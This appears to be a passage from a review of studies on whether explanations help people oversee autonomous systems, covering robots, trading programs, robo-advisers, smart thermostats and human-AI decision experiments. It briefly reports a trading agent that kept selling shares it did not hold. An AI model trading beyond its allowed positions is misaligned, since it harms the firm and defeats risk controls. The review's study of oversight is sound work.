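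The reasons came from an expert, who watched recorded missions and said aloud why the vehicle was acting as it did. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, the system compares the tree with the mission data so far and fills in a template with the possible reasons, each marked with high, medium or low confidence. The method works with any kind of control software because it doesn't use the software's internal workings. The reasons are therefore the expert's, and the study reports no test of whether they match how the software made its decisions.

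The 21 participants worked on software for such vehicles as operators, developers or engineers. In three groups of seven, they watched videos of three missions and rated how much the explanations improved their understanding. A brief explanation might be that the vehicle was using GPS to find its position, and the detailed version added that it was doing this at the start of a survey to improve the data.

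| Explanation | Understanding of how the vehicles work (1 to 7) | Understanding of what they were doing (1 to 7) | Trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 | 76.7 |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68.4 |
| Several brief reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72.0 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons did best on both questions about understanding. The differences in trust weren't significant, and the group that felt it understood the most didn't report the most trust. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think experts don't need the extra detail and may find it tiresome. By contrast, the online participants in Robb, Liu and Hastie's study of failing inspection robots did best with the fullest explanations.

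A good argument for giving several reasons is that the most likely one can change. In one mission it changed as more data arrived. The system then seemed inconsistent to people who had seen only one reason, while the others had known from the start that there were two possibilities. An operator who reads two reasons, each given with medium confidence, also knows to wait or look for more evidence, which a single confident sentence would discourage.

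The evidence for better understanding is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it by asking them to predict what a vehicle would do. The statistical tests also appear to treat each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. With seven people in each group, one or two generous raters could noticeably shift an average.

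Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose templates partly because their customers, including the military and energy companies, want the same event to produce the same sentence every time. A language model would write more fluently, but its wording would vary.

### Who has to trust a trading program

Several people in a trading firm have to decide whether to trust a program, and they need different things. The developer has to know whether the program learned a real pattern or a flaw in the data, so an explanation of the whole policy is useful. The trader on duty has to notice when today's behaviour is abnormal. The risk manager mainly has to know how much the program could lose before somebody stops it. Outside the firm, a market supervisor has to reconstruct what happened and establish who was responsible.

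European Union rules (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) require firms to test their trading algorithms before use and introduce them within preset limits. Firms must block orders above certain prices, values and volumes, monitor trading in real time, and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all outstanding orders. They must also review and validate their systems once a year. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Supervisors can demand a description of the strategies, but the rules don't require a firm to give a reason for each trade.

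A limit on a trading program works even if the program's explanations are false. The *TradeTrap* agent that kept selling shares it didn't have could have given reasons that looked sound. A cap on short positions, checked against the broker's records, would have stopped it early.

Limits act only once a program reaches them, so a program that loses a little every day because its pattern no longer holds may stay within every limit for months. An explanation could help a developer see what such a program still depends on, but the rules don't show how often developers or traders use explanations for this. Grid companies face a similar choice. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes that grid AI should advance from specification to offline development and then to supervised operation only when it meets set criteria, so trust would again be based on testing.

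### Explaining a trading agent to novices

*Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Malta, comes closest to testing explanations of a trading agent on people. Portelli used reinforcement learning to train four agents to trade shares in the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, and explained the agents' decisions with attribution scores, simple decision trees and narratives written by language models.

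The explanations were only partly faithful. Each decision tree correctly reproduced whether its agent was mainly buying, holding or selling between 49% and 58% of the time. An agent trades many shares at once, so one label for the whole portfolio also leaves out which shares it bought. The attribution methods didn't always agree. When Portelli used them to link inputs to returns, three ranked the inputs in much the same order (correlations of 0.86 to 0.92), while a fourth method's ranking had almost no correlation with the others (−0.12 to 0.15).

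The narratives introduced further errors. Depending on the language model and the instructions, between 0.8% and 43.5% of the inputs mentioned in a narrative were not on the list for that decision. Portelli also scored narratives on whether their tone matched the direction of the return, which is a strange criterion because a trade's profit isn't among the reasons for making it.

Twelve people then judged seven charts, each followed by a matching narrative. They had some background in finance, but Portelli classes them all as novices. Overall, they rated the explanations 4.08 out of 5 for clarity and 3.75 for trust. When they rated explanations individually, clarity averaged 4.38 but trust only 3.13. The trust ratings used statements such as "I would trust this explanation in a real trading scenario".

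Eleven of the 12 participants wanted charts and text together in a trading assistant. For working out an agent's reasoning, seven preferred the combination, five preferred text alone and nobody preferred charts alone. Several said they would use such an assistant alongside their own judgement. These are opinions about explanations, since nobody in the study made a trade or had to spot a bad one. Clear explanations could also be inaccurate. Eight of the 12 found the decision tree easiest to understand as a chart without text, but trees of that kind matched the agents' actions only about half the time.

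## Studies of home energy controllers and live investment platforms

Most participants in the experiments on investment advice risked a small bonus or nothing. People who invest their savings through a robo-adviser, or let a program control their home heating, bear the consequences of its decisions. The evidence about these people comes from one large randomised trial in finance, a few small field studies of home energy, and some laboratory experiments.

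### Explaining a risk score to paying clients

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a trial on the website of a leading French robo-adviser, which it does not name because of a confidentiality agreement. Clients answered questions about their finances, plans and attitude to risk. A program turned the answers into a risk score from 2 to 10 and recommended the matching portfolio. At a score of 2, 70% of the money went into funds that protect the capital, and at 10 all of it went into shares. Before signing, clients could accept the score or compare other portfolios and choose a different one.

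The website randomly assigned each client to see the score alone or the score with a bar chart. The bars showed how long people with that score invest, how likely they are to withdraw money, their attitude to risk and their financial means. Over 105 days, clients signed 4,645 contracts for a tax-efficient savings plan, 2,291 by those who saw the chart and 2,354 by those who did not.

Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of contracts with the chart (95% confidence interval 53.2% to 57.3%) and 54.63% without it (52.6% to 56.6%). Boulu-Reshef and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, so these are calculated from their figures.

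| Outcome | Estimated effect of the chart | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the recommended score | +0.6 percentage points | −2.2 to +3.5 |
| Difference between chosen and recommended score, if the client changed it | +0.04 points | −0.11 to +0.19 |
| Times the client went through the process | −1% | −5% to +4% |
| Times the client opened the comparison page | +7% | −12% to +30% |
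| Times the client changed the score there | +5% | −16% to +32% |

The interval for acceptance is slightly too narrow because some of the 3,856 clients signed more than one contract. In a regression that allows for this, the odds of acceptance with the chart were 1.01 times those without it (0.88 to 1.17). The trial therefore rules out a large average effect on acceptance. The effect on how often people looked at alternatives is much less certain, and the chart may have changed this by about a quarter.

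Many clients may have known what they wanted before they saw any explanation, so a chart about typical investors was unlikely to change their minds. Of the 2,093 contracts with a changed score, 1,645 had a riskier one. Nearly three quarters of the people who rejected a score of 8 chose 10, the all-share portfolio.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues did not preregister the trial, citing confidentiality and the company's timetable, although the company had no say over the analysis. The lack of preregistration is less worrying for the main result, which was null, because trying many analyses is more likely to produce a false effect than to hide a real one. It is a good reason to discount one subgroup result. Among clients who chose a safer portfolio than recommended, those who used a computer moved about 0.4 points further down the scale if they had seen the chart, but this effect disappeared when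 the researchers controlled for experience with the platform.

The analysis also covers only people who signed a contract. An explanation might reassure some visitors and drive others away, and the company kept the number of visitors confidential. If the website split visitors evenly, the similar numbers of contracts suggest that the chart changed the number of people who signed by less than about a tenth.

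### What equal acceptance rates leave open

The chart came directly from the company's scoring rule, not from a separate program that estimated the reasons for a score, but it described the average client with a given score. One client might get a 9 because she won't need the money for 25 years, and another because he earns a lot and enjoys risk. Both would see the same bars, and neither would learn which answers produced the score.

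A careful client could still have used the explanation to check the recommendation. For example, someone who needs the money in three years has reason to question a score of 9 after seeing that people with that score usually invest for much longer. If the explanation led this client to reject the score, it would have served its purpose but lowered the acceptance rate.

Nobody measured whether the recommended score suited each client, so the trial can't show whether the chart improved calibration. In this invented example, the score suits 80% of clients.

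| | Suitable scores accepted | Unsuitable scores accepted | All scores accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Helpful explanation | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| Harmful explanation | 50% | 75% | 55% |

All three rows would look the same in the trial. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues used two machine-learning methods to look for effects that differed between clients. The chart reduced acceptance by about 4 percentage points in the fifth of clients with the lowest estimated effects, and raised it by 4 or 5 points in the fifth with the highest. Large effects that cancel out are therefore unlikely across the differences the researchers could measure, such as wealth or the purpose of the investment, but these didn't include suitability. The Robex experiment deliberately included unsuitable plans, and explanations didn't help people reject them, so explanations of this kind probably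 do little either way.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that interactive, personal or narrative explanations might work better than their chart. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) also ran a field experiment on investment decisions, with a large European savings bank. But they studied whether human involvement in AI advice benefits customers, not whether explanations do.

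### An agent that chooses electricity tariffs

Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015), in *Tariff Agent*, gave people in Britain a program that could choose a new electricity tariff every day. The tariffs were imaginary, but the researchers metered each home's real electricity use and subtracted its cost from a budget of £30 or £80. Participants received whatever was left as a shopping voucher. Ten people used the program for two weeks, and another 12 used a revised version for six weeks.

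Participants could have the agent suggest a tariff by text message, switch tariffs and tell them, or switch without telling them. A web page listed the expected cost of each tariff and the forecast of the home's electricity use on which the costs were based. Another page compared past forecasts with what had happened. The text messages named the new tariff without giving a reason.

Nobody in either study chose to let the agent switch silently. Five of the 10 people in the shorter study and four of the 12 in the longer one let it switch as long as it told them. One said she wanted to know what was happening.

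The agent forecast that a home would use as much electricity each day as it had the day before. People who planned to do laundry or expected guests could enter a better forecast, and in the longer study they did so 110 times. Of those corrections, 85 (77%) led to the cheapest tariff, compared with 65% of the agent's choices in general. People may have stepped in on days that were easy to predict, but the explanation was still useful because they could see the forecast behind the agent's choice, compare it with their plans and correct it.

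Over the whole six weeks, however, participants ended up on the cheapest tariff only 61% of the time. With 12 people, the difference from the agent's 65% could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that people improved on the agent overall. They accepted 38% of the 139 suggestions they received by text. Alan, Costanza and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted and rejected suggestions were right, so their published results don't show whether people were rejecting the bad ones.

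The web page included the forecasting rule, yet several participants thought the agent was learning their habits. One believed it had probably become more accurate as it collected data, which was impossible under the rule. This is a problem for the argument from reasons, because people misunderstood the system even though a short, true explanation was on the screen.

Participants also tended to blame themselves for the agent's mistakes. One said, "I started trusting the machine more than I trusted myself". Alan, Costanza and colleagues think that sharing the blame may keep people from abandoning a system after an error. But people who blame themselves for a crude forecast's errors are less likely to learn when to doubt the forecast.

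Trust also depended on who provided the agent. Everyone in the shorter study distrusted energy companies, and many in the longer one would have preferred the government or an independent body to run the agent. The participants knew that the agent came from a university. People might trust the same messages much less if an energy supplier sent them.

### What people think a thermostat is learning

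In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) tested three thermostats in 30 British homes for four weeks. The price of heating changed every half hour and ranged from 5 to 35 pence, and each household kept what remained of a £100 budget. With the manual thermostat, people set a temperature for each price level. The other two learned these temperatures from people's adjustments, and a settings page listed each past adjustment with the price at the time.

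The two learning thermostats differed in how soon people saw the effect of a change. When someone pressed a button on the "direct" one, the program updated its estimate of what the person wanted and showed the new temperature at once. Changing the temperature by half a degree sometimes took several presses. The "indirect" one held the requested temperature for an hour and then returned to the temperature it had learned.

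Most people who had an opinion realised that the thermostat was matching temperatures to prices, but some thought it was learning what they liked at different times of day. That mistake was more common among people with the indirect thermostat. An antiques dealer with the direct one described the learning correctly, while two computer science students with the indirect one did not. People may therefore learn more from watching the effect of their own input than from reading a page of records, although the evidence comes from interviews with 26 households across all three designs.

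A "boost" button let people override the thermostat for an hour. Households pressed it about 7 to 18 times on average, depending on the design, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some people pressed it because they were cold, and others because the price had dropped to 5 pence. One woman came home to find the house far too hot. The thermostat had worked as designed, but it did not account for the weather or for who was cooking. A message such as "Heating to 21 degrees because the price is low" would have accurately stated the program's reason, and it might have shown her which factors the program left out.

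In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) studied the original Nest thermostat, which did not explain its decisions. They interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, ten of which also kept diaries. Most of the main users were men, and many worked in software. The Nest built a heating and cooling schedule from people's adjustments, and it saved energy by switching to an "away" setting if its sensor detected no movement for about two hours.

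One man was working at home when the Nest switched to "away" and let the house warm up to about 27 °C. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the device every hour for six hours in case it had not detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house. He left the feature off anyway because he expected it to fail again. Another household relied on the feature and found out only after several hot days that it had stopped working. A third user thought he had accidentally taught the Nest not to switch to "away", and took months to conclude that it was badly placed to detect people.

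A sentence explaining the sensor might have spared these people a lot of guesswork. But Yang and Newman didn't compare the Nest with a version that gave explanations, and the British households misunderstood their thermostats even with explanations. Yang and Newman classified main and secondary users by their experience of the learning feature, and more than half of those they classified thought it worked well enough. Many of these satisfied users kept regular hours, which may have mattered more than understanding the thermostat.

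Once they had a schedule they could live with, most Nest users also looked at it less often. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), a follow-up to the research, found that this led to missed energy savings. Yang and Newman had already noticed that people wanted to understand the device mainly when something went wrong, so they recommended giving small pieces of explanation during ordinary use, for instance when someone changes the temperature. This would reach people who would never open a page about how the thermostat learns, but not those who no longer touch the thermostat.

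### Explained heat pumps and batteries in the laboratory

Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, tested explanations for a hybrid heat pump, which can switch between electricity and gas. They wanted people to trust the controller and leave it alone. They asked the controller's engineers what data each decision used and wrote explanation templates from the answers. When the system started heating early, for example, the message listed the indoor and outdoor temperatures, how well the home held its heat, and the user's settings. It could also mention cheaper electricity.

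Sixty people saw five simulated situations with a text explanation, a graph, both or neither. Explanations, especially in text, helped people better describe what the system was doing, but didn't significantly change how well they felt they understood it or how much they trusted it. People who felt they understood the system better did trust it more (a correlation of 0.61), but trust apparently wasn't related to how well they actually understood it.

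With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on trust. The controller was also working normally in all five situations, for example by heating early or waiting for a period of high demand to pass. Even if explanations had stopped people from fiddling with the controller, the experiment couldn't have shown whether explanations would also stop people from correcting a fault.

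*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) examines software that plans a week of battery charging and appliance use, using real London electricity prices that ranged from about 6 to 35 pence per kilowatt-hour. Users can ask why the software didn't, say, run the washing machine on Tuesday evening. The software then adds that run to the household's requirements, replans the week and shows the two schedules side by side.

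If *S* is the recommended schedule and *S*′ is the best one that also meets the request, then the cost of granting the request is

cost(*S*′) − cost(*S*).

This difference can't be negative if the software finds the cheapest schedules, because it could have chosen *S*′. A user who sees a cheaper alternative has therefore found a mistake in the planning. Few explanations let a householder check the software so easily, though the comparison still depends on correct prices and appliance data.

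Liu and colleagues recruited 128 people online and gave only some of them explanations of the recommended schedule. Those who got explanations were more satisfied with the schedule than those who didn't, rated it as more helpful, and tended to understand it better. The researchers didn't test whether people could use the explanations to catch a bad schedule.

Some researchers now use language models in place of householders. In *EnergyBridge* (2026), simulated family members judge an energy controller by the temperatures, the finished chores and the explanation they receive. In validation, the simulation ranked the competing methods correctly, and its acceptance rates were off by an average of 5.3 percentage points. That may be accurate enough to screen designs cheaply. But each simulated person's trust in automation is written into the character description, so the benchmark is poorly suited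 to studying how trust develops over a winter.

### A trial with a controller that is sometimes wrong

None of these energy studies varied whether the controller was right. The tariff agent made many mistakes, but the researchers didn't compare it with a better agent or with one that gave no explanations. As a result, nobody knows whether explanations help householders catch a controller's errors or only make them more comfortable with its decisions, which is one of the main gaps in the evidence.

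Tariffs would suit such a trial better than temperatures, because the meter shows by the next day which choice would have been cheapest. The right temperature depends on who is at home and what they are doing, so pressing "boost" doesn't prove that the thermostat was wrong. When Costanza, Fischer and colleagues tested a laundry-booking agent in ten homes (*Doing the laundry with agents*, 2014), they found similar tensions between the agent's calculations and the way people organise their lives.

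Researchers could give some households an agent with good forecasts and others one with poor forecasts, and explain the agent's choices to half of each group. They could then count how many of the agent's right and wrong choices people accepted, and refund any losses. If explanations raised the share of wrong choices that people reject from 20% to 30%, a trial with one wrong choice per household would need about 290 households with explanations and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if each household faced several wrong choices. The British tariff and thermostat studies had 52 households between them.

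The trial should run for months. In the six-week tariff study, visits to the website fell sharply after the first week, and a one-hour experiment that shows people every explanation can't show what happens once they stop reading. The trial should also include tenants. Weber-Kessel and Renz (2026), in *Digital Heating Controls in Practice*, point out that research on smart thermostats has focused mainly on homeowners. Many of the Nest users had bought the device themselves and were willing to work around its faults, but a tenant whose landlord installed the controller may be less patient.

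## Pooled results and tests of better explanations

Most studies of robots, energy controllers and trading programs are too small to detect a modest effect of explanations on people's decisions. Pooling many experiments gives more precise estimates, but most of those experiments concern other tasks. Some researchers have varied the explanations, or what comes with them, to find out what helps people reject a system's wrong decisions.

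### Small average gains

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles in which people chose between set answers. Across 4,589 participants, people with explained AI advice did better on average than people with no help. The average gain over unexplained AI advice, measured across 7,706 participants, was small.

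The true gain may be smaller still, because Haag found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. It made no significant difference whether the explanations scored the inputs, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

A small gain in performance also doesn't show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since simply persuading them to agree with an AI that is usually right raises their accuracy.

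These averages apply only partly to autonomous systems. In a typical pooled experiment, a volunteer works on a task for a single session and can accept or reject each answer before anything happens. An investor reading a robo-adviser's recommendation and a grid operator reading a proposed switching action have much the same choice. But a robot's operator can't reject a turn the robot has already made, and a single session is poor evidence of how a householder will respond to a heating controller after two winters of use.

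Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions about deception. They did little for judgments of positive or negative tone, because they added hardly any useful information to what people could already get from the text. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they miss. For a substation robot, that might mean finding out which false alarms operators already recognise from the map.

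### When people learn whether they were right

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 74 studies that compared people, an AI and the two together on the same task. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations didn't change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, suspected that participants had too little chance to learn. They rechecked all 370 experimental conditions in the meta-analysis for whether people found out the correct answer after each case.

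The table gives the pair's performance relative to the better of the two working alone, in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), with 95% credible intervals. A negative number means the pair did worse.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

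When people received explanations but never learned the outcome, the person and the system together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people also learned the outcome, the pair tended to do better than either alone, though the interval includes zero. Among studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that learning the outcome made a difference.

This makes sense if people have to learn how much weight to give an explanation. Someone who reads that a verdict rests on the camera, and then repeatedly finds gunmen the camera missed, can learn to doubt such verdicts. Someone who never finds out about the misses has only an explanation that sounds reasonable. The reconnaissance games fit this pattern, since some explanations helped and players learned at once whether the robot was right. So does the experiment about students who might drop out, where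 explanations made no clear difference and participants didn't learn the outcomes until the end.

But Berger and colleagues go too far when they conclude that explanations are useful only with feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned who received it. Studies with feedback may have used easier tasks, or AIs that were closer to people in ability. The gap in ability matters because the measure compares the human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone. If an AI is far better than its users, almost any override will make the pair do worse than the AI alone, with or without explanations.

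The lack of feedback is a problem across the field. Studies used a median of 30 cases, typically in one session with no practice. Berger and colleagues also cite a separate review of 124 studies, only six of which gave feedback. Most of what researchers know about explanations therefore comes from people who had no chance to learn whether the explanations were any good.

### Narratives that discourage checking

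The best field evidence on narratives comes from a competition for health projects. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They had 228 people, including 72 experts connected with the organisation, screen 48 real entries and decide whether each was good enough for the next round. The screeners sometimes worked alone, sometimes saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and sometimes saw a written rationale as well.

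Some of the criteria were factual and others were matters of judgment. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, including a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. When the grounds were a matter of judgment, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as the other screeners. Screeners can check a fact in the application, so this result fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

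GPT-4 produced both the recommendations and the rationales by generating likely text. The rationales may not describe what led to the recommendations, and Lane and colleagues don't claim that they do.

It is less certain whether the narratives made decisions worse, because the paper's conclusion has changed between versions. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that both groups with AI did better than people alone, and that narratives raised compliance without improving decision quality. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that in the newest version, only recommendations without narratives improved decisions. Narratives led screeners to follow more incorrect recommendations to reject, so they turned down entries that an independent expert panel would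 have advanced.

In all the later versions, narratives made people more compliant but no more accurate, and this finding deserves the most weight. The stronger claim that narratives caused harm rests on treating the panel's opinion as correct. That is reasonable, but the panel's opinion is a less clear-cut standard than whether a building contained gunmen. Rejected entries are not reviewed again, just as a profitable trade that a trader is persuaded to veto never appears in the accounts.

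Wright reports that the researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text when they would otherwise have checked for themselves. Eye tracking gives some support for this. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' eyes towards the explanation and away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Participants liked the explanations, and several said the explanations would make them more willing to act on the advice. Yet they accepted no more of it and were no more confident in their decisions.

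### Feeling that the system is transparent

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues investigated why explanations might lead people to follow bad advice. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the verdict, based on SHAP scores. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback.

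Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, other things being equal. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with following more wrong advice, and this second effect was larger than the first.

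The experiment gives much weaker evidence about explanations than this suggests. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not the feeling of transparency, so a person who is generally well disposed towards AI may call it transparent, call it competent and follow it without any of these causing the others. The explanations themselves had little effect. The published correlations imply that, over the 12 cars, people with explanations switched from a right answer to a wrong one an average of about 0.3 more times than people without, and from wrong to right about 0.1 more times. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

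The AI's advice did some harm, with or without explanations. On average, each person abandoned one correct answer because of the AI and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones. No explanation would have prevented this, because the AI was right only half the time and the participants couldn't judge the answers well themselves.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A one-sided narrative leaves out whatever counts against the decision. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge an answer better when they see arguments both for and against it. They compare this to asking reviewers for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

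They recruited high-school graduates because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, that the language model DeepSeek R1 had given to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

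There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the model's answers, another also saw its full written reasoning, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
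|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

The paper's separate figures for accuracy and recall (the share of right answers accepted) provide a check. Because half the answers were right,

wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

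This gives acceptance rates of about 61% for right answers and 53% for wrong answers with no explanation. The corresponding rates are about 75% and 58% with one-sided arguments, 76% and 55% with the full reasoning, and 68% and 47% with both sides. The two sets of figures differ by about a point.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw none, and about as many wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide as with two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

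Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Yet they write that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust. They attribute the high figure in the no-explanation group to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limits.

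None of these comparisons is very reliable, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The difference between two groups in the share of wrong answers accepted could be off by about 14 points either way, so the 7-point drop with two-sided explanations may well be due to chance. Detecting a drop of that size would take nearly 200 people in each group. Full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased the share of right answers accepted by just enough to distinguish the increases from chance, before correcting for the fact that four kinds of explanation were tested.

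So the experiment doesn't show that two-sided explanations work better than the others. They are still promising, because they are the only kind here that seemed to make people noticeably more willing to reject wrong answers. Which kind is best also depends on how accurate the AI is. At 50% accuracy, full reasoning and two-sided explanations led to equally good judgments. If the AI were right 90% of the time, and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with full reasoning and 66% with two-sided explanations.

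Participants also said after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes least often for the model's actual reasoning (56.5% of the time) and most often for the one-sided arguments (83%), which a different model had written without access to that reasoning. A designer who chose explanations by asking users would therefore pick unfaithful ones.

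Participants also gave too much weight to whether the full reasoning seemed helpful. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when it did and 36% of the time when it didn't. The published rates imply that the answer was right about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second, so reasoning that seemed unhelpful was only a weak sign of a wrong answer.

### Making answers cheaper to check

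People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer still requires reading the passage. In such cases, one would expect people either to do the task themselves or to accept the answer without checking it.

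They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because following the AI's explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand and higher pay for correct answers each reduced it further. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

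This is stronger evidence for the verification thesis than Fok and Weld's table of earlier results, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied the difficulty of the task and of the explanation. It also helps explain why so many other experiments found no effect. But anyone can confirm the answer to a maze by looking, which is true of few decisions about savings.

Another approach is to force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. In earlier work that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, this made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. People also tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so using a trust questionnaire to choose between those designs would have led to a bad choice.

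Checking gets harder to justify as systems improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose one in a thousand of the substation robot's messages is wrong. If its operator spends 30 seconds checking each message, finding one error takes more than eight hours. If each message comes with a photograph that takes three seconds to look at, finding an error takes 50 minutes, and the operator is much less tempted to skip the check.

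### Confidence that matches accuracy

A confidence score requires almost no checking. It helped players reject a faulty robot's verdicts, but it could only mislead in the experiment on share prices, where confident predictions were wrong half the time. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested both situations in one experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. For each of 20 logic puzzles, their 184 participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

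The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence matched its accuracy, meaning it was either confident and right or unsure and wrong. On seven it was either confident and wrong or unsure and right. On the other five its confidence was medium.

When the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw its advice (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), compared with only 2 points (0 to 4) when it didn't. Most people who had got the puzzle wrong kept their own answer when the AI gave the right one with low confidence.

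The design partly determines the size of the contrast. Someone who copied confident answers and ignored hesitant ones would do as well as possible on the matched puzzles and as badly as possible on the others. The experiment therefore shows mainly that people take confidence labels at face value. It had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it can't show whether labels help overall. The two sets of puzzles were also different, and everybody saw them in the same order.

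People don't seem very good at noticing when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Participants rated advice only slightly more useful when the two matched (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), but much more useful when the AI sounded sure than when it sounded unsure (2.48 against 1.87). A company that followed its customers' ratings would make its system sound more certain.

Developers can do this checking for users by collecting the decisions that a system made with 90% confidence and counting how many were right. The wording of a narrative is much harder to check, which is a good reason to prefer a number. But the count is valid only for conditions similar to those in which the system made the decisions.

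### Telling people what the system can't do

A designer can also tell people about a system's weaknesses in advance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in Britain and a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person rated 15 of the program's predictions, shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most.

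Beforehand, each participant saw an introduction with either no examples or examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the mole was the same.

That warning affected how people rated individual predictions, compared with getting no examples. It had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the program once the researchers allowed for differences between people, such as how readily they trust AI in general. It made no difference whether the examples were flattering or unflattering. Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never found out which predictions were right.

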